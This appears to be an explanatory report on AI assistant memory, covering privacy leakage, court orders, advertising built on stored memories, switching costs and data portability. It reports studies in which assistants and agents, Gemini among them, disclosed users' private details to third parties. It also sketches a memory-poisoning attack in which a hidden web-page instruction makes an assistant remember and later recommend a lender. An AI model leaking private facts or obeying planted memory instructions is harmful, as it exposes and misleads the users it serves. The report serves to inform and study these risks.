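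Training can reduce inappropriate disclosure. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), security researcher Bruce Schneier highlighted a method that did so substantially with only 700 invented examples. But when *It Takes Two* (2026) applied this method to a small Qwen model and tested it on the CIMemories tasks, the model still disclosed about 21% of the facts inappropriately, down from 26% before training. The paper's own method kept the figure below 5%. The failures in CIMemories therefore don't look like an inevitable result of memory, at least for written messages.

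Agents that operate a computer still disclose information inappropriately. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in simulated apps. Among the runs in which the agent completed its task, Opus disclosed something inappropriate in 6 of 14 and Sonnet in 8 of 10. The samples are small, but the researchers chose these two models because they had disclosed the least in an earlier round.

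Jarin and colleagues ran a similar test on a commercial product, having Gemini send emails from an account with memory turned on. Of the 83 kinds of personal detail tested, 59 reached the recipient at least once, although none had come up in the chat that produced the email. They included a home address, immigration status and an emergency procedure after a miscarriage. Gemini disclosed any given detail 32% of the time. The prompts resembled those an attacker might hide in a web page, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary emails contain such details. The other four assistants did not send emails on their own in these tests.

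An assistant can also reveal a fact without stating it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 carried out routine tasks with 15 memories about a fictional user in its context window. A program then tried to identify those memories from the text Claude wrote, and it could sometimes do so better than chance even for a memory the text never discussed. If the woman's assistant writes to a car dealer asking for a small loan with the right to pause payments, the dealer may well guess that her job is insecure, even though the assistant has not mentioned it.

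### How users weigh benefit against discomfort

People often accept a system that profiles them until it surprises them. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a research prototype that observes what people do on their computers and writes statements about them. Participants flagged only 7 of 180 statements as violating contextual integrity. But one participant was unsettled when the system named some of their friends, even though they presumed the names had come from emails.

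Users also misjudge the risks when they weigh the benefits. Zaman and Hoque cite a 2024 study in which Zhiping Zhang and colleagues examined how chatbot users weigh convenience against privacy. Most users wrongly assumed that a sensitive disclosure would stay within one chat. Someone who believes this may describe her symptoms to get a better answer, but she might not agree to a lasting record of them. The friends in the emails, like the people for whom Muse keeps contact pages, have no say in this tradeoff.

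### Who else can obtain the record

A company's memory system often resembles an ordinary customer database, as lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*. The saved information is identifiable and searchable, unlike what a model learned from its training data. This makes it easier for the company to correct or delete an entry, but also easier for someone else to demand, steal or buy it.

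Courts can make a company keep data that users have deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence. On May 13, 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chatbot output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including temporary chats, but not to Enterprise customers. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, though it had to keep the chats it had already preserved. In January 2026, a district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

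The users had no part in this dispute. If the woman had deleted her chat in June 2025, OpenAI would still have had to keep a copy of what she wrote about the department. Removing her name would help, but someone who knows the company might still recognize the reorganization she described.

Attackers can steal a record or change it. Loomba and Leong point out that attackers have a reason to tamper with stored information when it shapes an assistant's later behavior. For example, the woman might ask her assistant to summarize a web page about car loans, and the page might contain a hidden instruction to remember that she prefers a certain lender. Weeks later, the assistant recommends that lender, and she assumes it has compared the alternatives. Jarin and colleagues did not test this attack, but the effect of pasted phrases like "remember that" suggests it could work. Theft can be even simpler,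 since anyone who gets into her account can ask the assistant about her.

A failed company's records can pass to a buyer. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company offered its models, its training data and its users' private conversations for sale or license. A bankruptcy court tries to raise as much money as it reasonably can for creditors, and intimate conversations may be worth a lot to another AI company.

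The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the planned sale of Character.AI chats. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarizes their case from a press release by California's attorney general. The sale would cover more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The data linked each chat to a user's profile and included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it flagged. Some people had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. The company had said in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information.

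The buyer's identity was another concern. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only publicly named bidder had existed for one day when it was selected. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew whether the company had ever had the right to collect and use the data. A pause would have protected users better than a quick auction, but a company running out of money may not be able to wait.

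Character.AI held the auction anyway. In early December, it announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. The company says the service will continue and the buyer will receive user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. That exception addresses the attorneys general's most urgent objection, but adults' conversations would still go to a company they did not choose, regardless of the terms of the old privacy policy.

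### Technical protections

Better notices could help users catch a mistake early. Zaman and Hoque suggest that an assistant show a short message, with an undo button, whenever it stores something about a user's health. ChatGPT already had a "memory updated" notice, but it did not always appear when they tried it. They also propose letting users block whole subjects, so that an assistant could remember a writing style but not a diagnosis. Both ideas depend on software recognizing sensitive information, which is difficult in cases like the woman's remark about her department.

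Query rewriting removes personal details from a question before the assistant receives it. Dash and colleagues built a tool that turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 queries, human annotators found nearly all the rewritten versions more private and judged that the answers remained useful in about nine out of ten cases. But the company still receives the question from the same account and can guess why the user asked. The tool also has to read the original question, so it protects users only if they can trust whoever runs it. It cannot help with questions where the personal details matter, such as how much someone can borrow on her salary.

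Encryption protects stored memories from a thief who copies the database without the key. But an assistant needs readable text to produce an answer, and if the company holds the key, it can read the memories and a court can order it to hand them over. Meta has announced an encrypted version of Muse that is meant to prevent this, though it would not stop an agent from putting an accurate memory into an email to the wrong person.

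*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, also covers differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated randomness so that the output reveals little about any single piece of data. Because randomness makes answers less exact, one system applies it only to the sensitive words in a record. An inexact answer may be acceptable for a question about typical household budgets, but an assistant that plans meals has to get a nut allergy right.

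Temporary chats are the simplest protection, because they do not appear in the user's history or add anything to memory. But the company still processes them, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons, or longer if a court requires it. Users must also know in advance what they will want forgotten. If the woman had asked for help with her email in a temporary chat, the assistant would not have known about her fear in October or warned her about the loan.

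## How do companies earn money from what an assistant knows?

When the woman asks in October how big a car loan she can afford, the company that runs the assistant can earn money from her in several ways. She may already pay it a monthly fee. A lender may pay to appear below the answer. A car dealer may pay to reach her on Instagram that evening. If an agent orders the car for her, the seller may owe the company a commission. The assistant's record that she fears losing her job affects only some of these payments.

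Privacy policies usually allow companies to do more than they have said they do. A clause that lets a company use memories for ads therefore doesn't prove that it uses a particular memory for ads.

### What the user model adds to each source of revenue

Companies sell memory as part of a subscription. OpenAI brought its Go plan to the United States for $8 a month, promising more messages, images, file uploads and memory than on the free plan, according to its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The woman's record adds to subscription income if it makes the answers worth paying for or makes her slower to cancel. Go subscribers also see ads, so OpenAI can earn both subscription and advertising income from the same memory.

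A contextual ad needs no user model. A lender bids for conversations about car loans, and the company shows the ad to whoever is having one. But many conversations have nothing to do with shopping. An OpenAI marketing executive said in August 2026 that 20% of ChatGPT's weekly users show "commercial intent", according to eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. With memory, a company can also sell ad space beside conversations unrelated to shopping. If a user asks about car loans on Monday, a lender's ad could appear below a recipe on Thursday.

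Stored information can also raise the price of an ad. OpenAI sells space through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", as it tells advertisers in OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. It gives no formula there. In a common version of this auction, the company multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the estimated chance that the user will click. The advertiser with the highest score wins and pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score. The company's expected income from showing the ad once therefore equals the runner-up's score. These invented numbers show what a memory could change:

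| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click, judging by the question alone | Score | Chance of a click, with the memory about her job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car lender | $4 | 2% | 8 cents | 2% | 8 cents |
| Car dealer | $5 | 1% | 5 cents | 1% | 5 cents |
| Lender that allows payment pauses | $3 | 1% | 3 cents | 4% | 12 cents |

Without the memory, the ordinary lender wins, and the company can expect 5 cents each time it shows the ad. If the company uses the memory, the lender that allows pauses wins instead, and the expected revenue rises to 8 cents. The woman may be better off too, since this loan suits her situation. OpenAI refers only to "select signals" from a person's wider use of ChatGPT, so it is unknown whether it would use such a memory.

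A company can earn ad money from an assistant that shows no ads if it uses the chats to learn what people want and sells ads on its other services, such as a feed or a search page. A company that earns commissions can also benefit from stored information, which can help its agent finish a purchase because the agent already has the user's address, budget and clothing size. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said merchants would pay a small fee on each completed sale.

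Improving the product earns money only indirectly, by making the next model easier to sell. OpenAI may train on memories unless the user opts out. According to MediaPost, Google trains on prompts, responses, and the summaries and inferences it uses to answer, but not directly on a connected Gmail inbox. Google says in an April 2026 help page that human reviewers see some of this material. A lasting record could be especially useful for training because it can show how advice turned out. If the woman mentions in December that she can't make her payments, the company has a reason to doubt its answer from October.

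### OpenAI's path from "last resort" to 100,000 advertisers

Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI at a Harvard event in May 2024. When the company later decided to run ads, Search Engine Land recalled that he had also warned they could erode trust. *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Workshop Digital, attributes the change to competition and rising infrastructure costs. This is an outsider's interpretation, but OpenAI also cites the cost of keeping its Free and Go plans fast and reliable as a reason for ads.

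OpenAI CEO Sam Altman stopped work on advertising on December 2, 2025, under an internal "code red", according to PPC Land. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that ads were coming to ChatGPT. It began testing them in the United States on February 9, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. Advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000, which kept small businesses out.

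By late March, ChatGPT ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year from over 600 advertisers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*, which cites Reuters. In May, OpenAI let US advertisers buy ads themselves and pay by the click. By August 31, the rate had reached $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). This rate projects recent sales over a full year, so OpenAI was taking in roughly $83 million a month and had not yet earned $1 billion from ads.

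On October 21, OpenAI said that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT and that ads were available in 89 countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and reports 20,000 advertisers in late August. The 100,000 figure includes everyone who has advertised since February, so some may have advertised once and stopped.

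### Where ChatGPT's memories can select ads

In the United States, past chats have been able to influence ChatGPT ads since they launched. The Thai version of OpenAI's launch announcement, *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, also lists memory. Users have one setting for personalized ads in general and another for whether past chats and memory contribute to them.

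Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported in May that US advertisers could also reach logged-out users. OpenAI has no saved memories for these people, so it has to target ads mostly by what they are asking about.

Personalized ChatGPT ads were not initially available in Europe, according to the help page as it stood in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced on August 18 that ads would reach 31 European countries the following week, which matches the number in the European Economic Area plus Switzerland. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes ads based on the current topic, general location and device type, and reports that OpenAI will ask users to opt in before it personalizes them. The article names no country, but it appeared on August 31 and fits the European launch.

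OpenAI lists no such exception for the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan or the other countries where it has introduced ads, so its general rule would allow it to use memories to select ads there if personalization is on. But the company also says that its use of wider context depends on the country, and it doesn't list the countries.

According to TrustPrompt's *ChatGPT's New Privacy Policy*, personalization was on by default in March 2026, when only people in the United States saw ads. This evidence is weak because TrustPrompt is a vendor's blog and OpenAI's help page doesn't state the default. A screenshot on the help page shows both switches on, but it may only illustrate the controls.

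Users who turn personalization off still see ads about the current topic. Free users can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages and losing tools such as image generation. OpenAI also doesn't show ads in temporary chats or to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. It predicts age from usage patterns and the general topics a person discusses, so some profiling helps keep ads away from children.

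OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. This rule covers where ads appear, but the help page is less clear about whether a stored health detail can help select an ad beside a recipe. This matters because ChatGPT had stored health details about many of the volunteers in Dash and colleagues' study.

### What advertisers receive

OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as views, clicks, completed purchases and their own ad spending. It does not give them users' chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses. However, if a user chooses to message a business through its ad, the business sees those messages.

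TrustPrompt rightly points out that, under this promise, OpenAI can still use a conversation commercially without letting advertisers see it, because OpenAI does the matching itself. A magazine can similarly use what it knows about its subscribers to choose a leaflet for each envelope without giving anyone the address list.

Advertisers can learn something about a user's conversation when the user clicks on an ad. Businesses describe the conversations they want to appear in, and they can add tracking labels to the link in an ad. Suppose a lender runs a separate ad for conversations about losing a job. When someone clicks on it, the lender can see from the label which ad brought them there, and if they fill in an application, the lender can link their name to that information. OpenAI says it has guardrails against narrow targeting, which may prevent the more intrusive versions of this.

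OpenAI also receives data from businesses about what people do after seeing an ad. Businesses can send this data through OpenAI's Pixel, a piece of code they add to their websites, or its Conversions API, which does a similar job between servers. OpenAI can then favor ads that lead to purchases. Since the summer of 2026, businesses have also been able to use custom audiences, which in online advertising usually let a business target people on a list it already has.

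In September, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. An agent that could draw on ChatGPT's memories of a user would be much more like a salesperson who knows the customer than an ad below an answer is. OpenAI has not announced such access, and its promise to keep memories from advertisers seems to rule it out.

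### Meta's two policies

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used what people type or say to Meta AI to choose the posts, videos and ads they see on its other apps. Meta (2025) said in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* that it would do this in "most regions". The first rollout left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Someone who chats about hiking may see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots. Meta compares this to liking a page about hiking. The comparison works for hobbies, but people may also tell an assistant things they probably wouldn't reveal by liking a page, such as that their department is closing.

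Meta says it does not show ads based on conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. Debt and job worries are not on this list. Meta made no similar promise about posts and reels, so a conversation about an illness could affect someone's feed in a country where the policy applies, though Meta has not said this happens.

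People can adjust their ads and feeds through existing controls, but Meta announced no setting that stops AI chats from influencing them. However, Meta uses AI chats from WhatsApp across its apps only if the user has added their WhatsApp account to the same Accounts Center as their other Meta accounts.

The revised privacy policy allows more than the hiking example shows. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that it covers prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback. It also lets Meta use AI interactions to develop its AI and to personalize ads on its Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps. So a conversation with Meta AI may influence which ad appears in another company's game.

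Meta promises to keep Muse conversations out of this system and plans to earn commissions from businesses instead, as Mark Zuckerberg explained on October 21, 2026. Osmonbekov reports that shopping is the most common use of Muse and that the average purchase exceeds $200. Muse will be free except for heavier use or more advanced models.

Zuckerberg said Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user of its existing apps, and he expects more from Muse. If the existing figure is $300 and Meta takes a 5% commission on purchases made through Muse, it would earn $10 on a $200 purchase and need 30 such purchases a year from each user to match the $300. At 2%, it would need 75. Both rates are guesses, but at either one Meta needs people to buy through Muse often. Knowing what they want and when they are likely to buy would help, even if advertisers learn nothing about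 them.

### Google's change of October 16, 2026

For years, Google promised not to use people's email and photos for ads. Until October 16, 2026, its privacy policy ruled out "personalized ads based on your content from Drive, Gmail, or Photos". *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares this wording with the new policy, which keeps the promise but makes an exception for users who have chosen to share data from these apps with another Google service that can show personalized ads.

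Google's example of such sharing is Personal Intelligence, which now works in Search as well as Gemini. One connection gives access to a group of services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights and Hotels. The exception does not affect people who have connected nothing. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026) identifies a second addition, under which Search may process some connected data to personalize content, including ads.

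Google responded that connecting apps is optional and that it will not base ads directly on anyone's inbox or photo library. However, Google explains on its help page for Search that it may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from these sources to personalize results, and that the "same info may be used to show you ads". If the woman had connected her inbox, Search could infer from the personnel department's email that she may lose her job. Google could then use that inference to help select an ad without basing the ad directly on the email.

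In describing how it trains its models, Google says that the summary of a short email may be the email itself. Google does rule out personalized ads based on sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation and health, and it gives advertisers no access to the inbox.

Some people connected their accounts under a different promise. When Google brought Personal Intelligence to AI Mode, the conversational part of Search, it said it would not use the connected data for ads, according to PhoneArena's *Google Search’s AI Mode just got a new superpower*. Those users chose to connect their email to get better answers. Shah (2026) pointed out in November, in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, that they can disconnect it. But Sood (2026) warns in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that data Google has already saved in its Search history may remain.

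### Companies without ads, and companies still deciding

Anthropic refused advertising in February 2026. *Claude is a space to think* said that Claude would show no sponsored links beside conversations and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less revenue by refusing ads than a company with a billion mostly free users would. It still wants Claude to help people buy things when they ask. Anthropic could change this policy, as Meta could change its promise about Muse, but it said that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the policy.

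Perplexity moved away from ads. It started testing sponsored questions in November 2024, and in April 2025 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said data from the company's web browser could help it show "hyper personalized" ads. By February 2026, the Financial Times was reporting that Perplexity had phased out ads because executives feared the ads would make users distrust its answers.

Microsoft has shown ads in its consumer chatbot, Copilot, since 2023, when it was called Bing Chat. Amazon added sponsored products to its shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024. In July 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said he saw room for advertising in conversations with the company's voice assistant, Alexa+, though he was not describing an actual product. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that xAI would let them pay to appear in Grok's suggestions when a user is trying to solve a problem their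 product could fix, which is a form of contextual advertising.

| Product and place | Date of the policy or statement | How the company earns from ads or purchases | What can select an ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, United States | February 2026 | Ads on Free and Go | Current chat; also past chats and memories if the user's settings allow it |
| ChatGPT, EEA and Switzerland | August 2026 | Ads on Free and Go | Current chat and basic context; no personalized ads initially |
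| Meta AI, most regions | December 2025 | Ads on Meta's other apps | AI chats, except on listed sensitive topics |
| Muse, United States and Canada | October 2026 | Planned fee from businesses on sales | No ads |
| Google Search with connected apps | October 2026 | Ads in Search services | Also summaries, excerpts and inferences from connected data |
| Claude | February 2026 | None from ads | No ads |
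| Perplexity | February 2026 | None from ads | No ads |
| Copilot | Since 2023 | Ads | At least the current chat |
| Rufus (Amazon) | Since 2024 | Sponsored products | At least the current chat |
| Grok (xAI) | August 2025 | Planned ads | The problem the user asks about |

### How much the ads bring in

OpenAI's ads still bring in little compared with the rest of the company. Search Engine Land put OpenAI's total revenue in January 2026 at an annualized $20 billion. The ad business of August would have been 5% of that, and a smaller share of the company's total revenue by then. If about 10 million more people, or about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, subscribed to Go at the US price of $8 a month, they would bring in as much as all the ads did at their August rate.

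The ads also pay for only part of the computing. OpenAI's computing cost an estimated $9 billion or more in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. That figure covers the whole company, including paying customers, and OpenAI has not said how much of it goes to free users. If free users accounted for only a quarter of the cost, ads at the August rate would still cover less than half of that quarter. OpenAI's use of computing has also roughly tripled every year since 2023.

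By May 2026, OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion in ad revenue that year and $100 billion a year by 2030. The first target looks out of reach, because OpenAI would have had to earn roughly six times its August rate from September onward. The second would require more than $80 a year from each of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT weekly in October, compared with less than a dollar in August. The gap gives OpenAI a strong reason to use memories for ads more widely, though not a decisive one, because search engines became very profitable mainly by using what people had just typed.

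Meta's incentive is easier to see. It earned $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in OpenAI's annualized August figure about every day and a half. If conversations with Meta AI made its ads just 1% more valuable, Meta would gain about $2.5 billion a year without showing any ads in the chat. The company has not published the actual effect.

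## Does stored memory make it harder to switch assistants?

Suppose the woman with the car loan dislikes the lender's ad below her answer and decides to try an assistant without ads. She can open an account in a minute. But when she asks the new assistant how much she can borrow, it bases its answer on her salary alone, because she hasn't told it that her job may be at risk. To get equally good advice, she has to repeat what she told the old assistant, and she may not remember all of it.

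### Bargains first, higher prices later

A switching cost is what a user loses in time, money or quality by moving to a rival service. Paul Klemperer and other economists have modeled such costs since the 1980s. In their models, a company accepts losses to win customers if it expects to earn more from them later, when switching costs discourage them from leaving. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs" in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007).

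Suppose two companies each spend $10 a month to serve a user, and moving between them costs her the equivalent of $60 in time and worse answers. Once she has chosen one, it can charge her $15 a month for a year before she gains by leaving for a rival that charges $10. Both companies know this in advance, so they compete for the extra $60 by offering new users six free months. Over 18 months she pays $180, the same as she would have paid at $10 a month with no switching cost.

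So switching costs don't always leave users worse off, but they do if companies have little competition for new users or if people don't foresee those costs. Memory makes them hard to foresee because it builds up gradually while people are thinking about other things. Users may also later face more ads or weaker privacy promises, not just higher prices. When Google changed its policy on connected data in October 2026, people who relied on Gemini's knowledge of their email had more to lose by disconnecting it than new users did. That doesn't show that Google made the change because it expected them to stay.

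A growing company has a reason not to exploit its existing users by raising prices. It usually charges new users the same price, so a higher one will put them off. This reason weakens as growth slows.

### What a user would leave behind

Only memory that a user can't transfer makes it harder to switch assistants. If the new assistant received a perfect copy of the woman's record, the record would be just as useful to her there and would give her no reason to stay with the old one.

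A user who switches assistants can retype her salary, job title and preference for short answers in a few minutes. The patterns the old assistant inferred are harder to recreate, because it may have drawn conclusions from dozens of chats that she has never seen stated. She might miss its estimate of how much financial detail she can follow. If she were leaving Muse, though, she might be glad to lose a note that she responds to nudges late in the evening.

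Her emails stay in her inbox whichever assistant she uses, so moving a connected account may take only a new login and permission. Switching takes longer when an agent also has access to her calendar and payments and is halfway through several tasks. *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), from the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), notes that the personal data behind agents is richer than a chat history and that its location is less clear. DTI is a nonprofit that works with technology companies on moving personal data between services.

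Only the model provider can read some parts of an agent's working record. Earendil's *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) criticizes model providers for increasingly returning reasoning and compressed context to software developers in encrypted form. A developer can save everything the provider sends and still lack what another model would need to continue the work.

Switching can also be emotionally difficult. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving is harder when the record contains intimate disclosures and routines for coping with problems. Someone who has talked to an assistant about her divorce for a year may not want to tell the story again, even if a summary would take five minutes.

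### How the import tools work

Google introduced its import tools on March 26, 2026, acknowledging in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". In Gemini's settings, the user chooses "Import memory to Gemini" and copies a prompt written by Google. She pastes it into her old assistant, then pastes the reply into Gemini and clicks "Add memory". Gemini opens a new chat with this text and uses the details in later conversations, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

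Anthropic uses the same method and was experimenting with it by early March, when DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) appeared. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives the full prompt. The prompt asks the old assistant for every stored memory and anything it has learned from past chats, with dates and the user's own words where possible. It includes the instruction "Do not summarize, group, or omit any entries." It also names topics to cover, such as family, projects and preferred tone, and ends by asking whether the resulting list is complete.

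The user pastes the reply into Claude, which extracts key information and saves it as separate entries that she can review. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Claude would probably save the woman's fear for her department, but it might drop her son's nut allergy, in which case she would have to add it herself. To leave Claude, she can ask it to write out its memories verbatim, then save the answer.

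Google also accepts whole chat histories. The user downloads an archive from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it to Gemini as a ZIP file of up to 5 GB, which can take a day to process. OpenAI says its archive may take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. After the import, the user can search and continue the chats in Gemini. Google uses imported chats to train its models, so a user who opted out of training at OpenAI needs to check her settings at Google too.

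In April 2026, Google did not offer these tools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It was still promoting them elsewhere on November 19, in its *ICYMI* (2026).

### What the copy can lose or distort

The old assistant answers the import prompt by writing a new text about the user, which may leave things out. ChatGPT gave Jarin and colleagues far fewer details when they asked a general question than when they asked specific ones. Anthropic's list of topics may get more details than a general question would, but the user can't see the stored record, so she still can't check the reply against it.

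The text can also change the meaning of what it keeps. The woman wrote in March that she was worried about her department. ChatGPT might have stored this as a fear of losing her job and then described her in the export as anxious about money, and Claude might save only that she is anxious. Google's launch demonstration showed a pasted log whose text called it "a durable synthesis" of the user's memories. Gaertner observes that such a log contains less of what people said than of how a system interpreted it. Importing it can make a guess look like a fact. If ChatGPT wrongly inferred from her brother's CV that the woman was looking for work, Gemini would receive this as something she had pasted in herself.

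Even an exact copy of a user's stored memory may not work as well in a new assistant. DTI (2025) warns that different models can draw different inferences from the same data. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tested how changes to the surrounding software affect an agent's stored memory. Memory stored as a knowledge graph, which records facts as links between people and things, survived well. But when the researchers changed the embeddings used for search, they measured a retrieval miss rate of 40%. A new assistant can avoid that particular problem by computing its own embeddings from the imported text. The more important result for people who count on their full archive is that access to the raw history allowed the researchers to repair the damage in only one direction of the move.

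### Why challengers offer imports

Imports help small companies more than large ones. Suppose a market leader has 900 users and a challenger has 100, and easy imports persuade 5% of each group to move. The leader loses 45 users and gains 5, so it shrinks by about 4% while the challenger grows by 40%. Android Authority described Google's import tool as a way to overcome the advantage ChatGPT gained by being first.

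OpenAI has let users import their work from rival products, which many of the customers it wants already use. OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* explains how its coding agent, Codex, can import another agent's instructions, settings and sessions from the last 30 days. By August 2026, users could also import projects and chats into Codex and ChatGPT Work from Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork and from the coding tool Cursor, according to the French report *ChatGPT Work et Codex permettent désormais aux utilisateurs d'importer des projets*.

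A market leader still has some reason to make leaving easy, because people risk less by signing up for a service they can leave. This incentive is strongest with cautious new customers and weakest with users who have already stayed for years.

### The legal right to move data

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people in the EU the right to receive personal data they have "provided" to a company, in a structured, machine-readable format, and to pass it on to another company. The right applies only if the company processes the data automatically and relies on the person's consent or a contract with them. People can also demand a direct transfer between companies where technically feasible, but DTI says such transfers have rarely happened. Article 20 also doesn't require the new company to accept the data, so Google could leave European users out of its import tools without violating it.

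In guidelines from 2017, European data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include what people type and what a service observes about their use, such as a search history, but not what the company infers from this data. That covers the woman's messages and probably a close paraphrase of them, but probably not the conclusion that she is preparing for a layoff. Most of the saved memories that Dash and colleagues examined repeated or paraphrased the user, so people would have a good claim to much of the old list. Their claim to the newer combined summaries is weaker, because OpenAI's software draws each statement from many chats. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could read "provided" more broadly.

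Article 20 also protects other people's rights. If the woman asked Meta for Muse's page on her manager, the manager's privacy rights might limit what she could take with her. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue that current portability law still favors companies over the individuals it is meant to help.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. They must let users move data they provided or generated by using the service, free of charge and with continuous, real-time access. But this duty covers only services that the European Commission has individually designated, and each must belong to a category listed in the law. The list includes search engines and virtual assistants but has no category for generative AI. ICLE, a law and economics research center, concludes that the DMA can apply to a standalone AI service only if it fits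 an existing category.

The European Commission had to complete its first review of the law by May 3, 2026. Tech Policy Press reports that the Commission left the list unchanged and decided not to add generative AI for now. Groups including the Open Markets Institute had urged it to cover chatbots under the existing category of virtual assistants.

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a different law from the DMA. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this brings duties such as risk assessments and independent audits. It doesn't give users a right to move their memories. But the two laws define search engines in similar terms, and OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the DMA's threshold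 of 45 million. This strengthens the case for designating ChatGPT under the DMA as well, which would require a separate decision.

### Whether memory keeps people from leaving

There is much more theory than evidence behind the claim that memory makes users stay. *The Memory Wars* (2025) listed switching costs and the effect of memory on user retention among the things researchers had yet to measure. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* claims that memory raises switching costs and concentrates the market, but presents this as a proposition to be tested. Android Authority's remark that people stay with one chatbot to keep their history is plausible, but it is a technology site's observation, not a research finding.

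Companies' behavior is indirect evidence that stored memory makes switching harder. Google and Anthropic probably built import tools because they thought users minded starting over. Offering memory for free also fits the theory of early bargains, but it fits equally well with companies competing to offer a better product.

Some people do switch assistants. In March 2026, DTI described users choosing an assistant for its maker's values, sometimes in quick reaction to the news. Others try a new assistant without giving up the old one. Zuckerberg said that over 10 million people had used Muse by late October, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them stopped using ChatGPT.

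Using several assistants at once could make it easier to leave any one of them, because the others would already have some information about the user. But memory could also discourage people from using several, since dividing conversations between two assistants leaves both with an incomplete record. It is unclear which effect is stronger. A company could test this by randomly giving some new users memory and others none, then comparing how many in each group still use the product a year later and how many also use a rival. It would still have to distinguish people who stay because the answers are better from people who want to leave but don't want to lose their record.

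### Memory that users hold themselves

After an import, the woman has one record at the old company and another at the new one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) proposes a portable memory that she would control herself. Under its Human Context Protocol, she could share parts of it depending on who is asking and why. An assistant helping with the loan could receive her salary and her worry about work, but not her medical history.

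*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) suggests storing such a record in a "hub" of the user's choice, which different assistants could read and update through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking assistants to outside data and tools. But MCP does not standardize what a memory means, as *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) points out. Even if the hub delivered the note "User is careful with money" intact, one assistant might read it as a personality trait and another as a response to a possible layoff.

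Moure and colleagues see companies' incentives as the main obstacle. A market leader has little to gain from writing its best inferences into a record that rivals can read. It could join the system but contribute only harmless preferences, unless the law or large customers demanded more.

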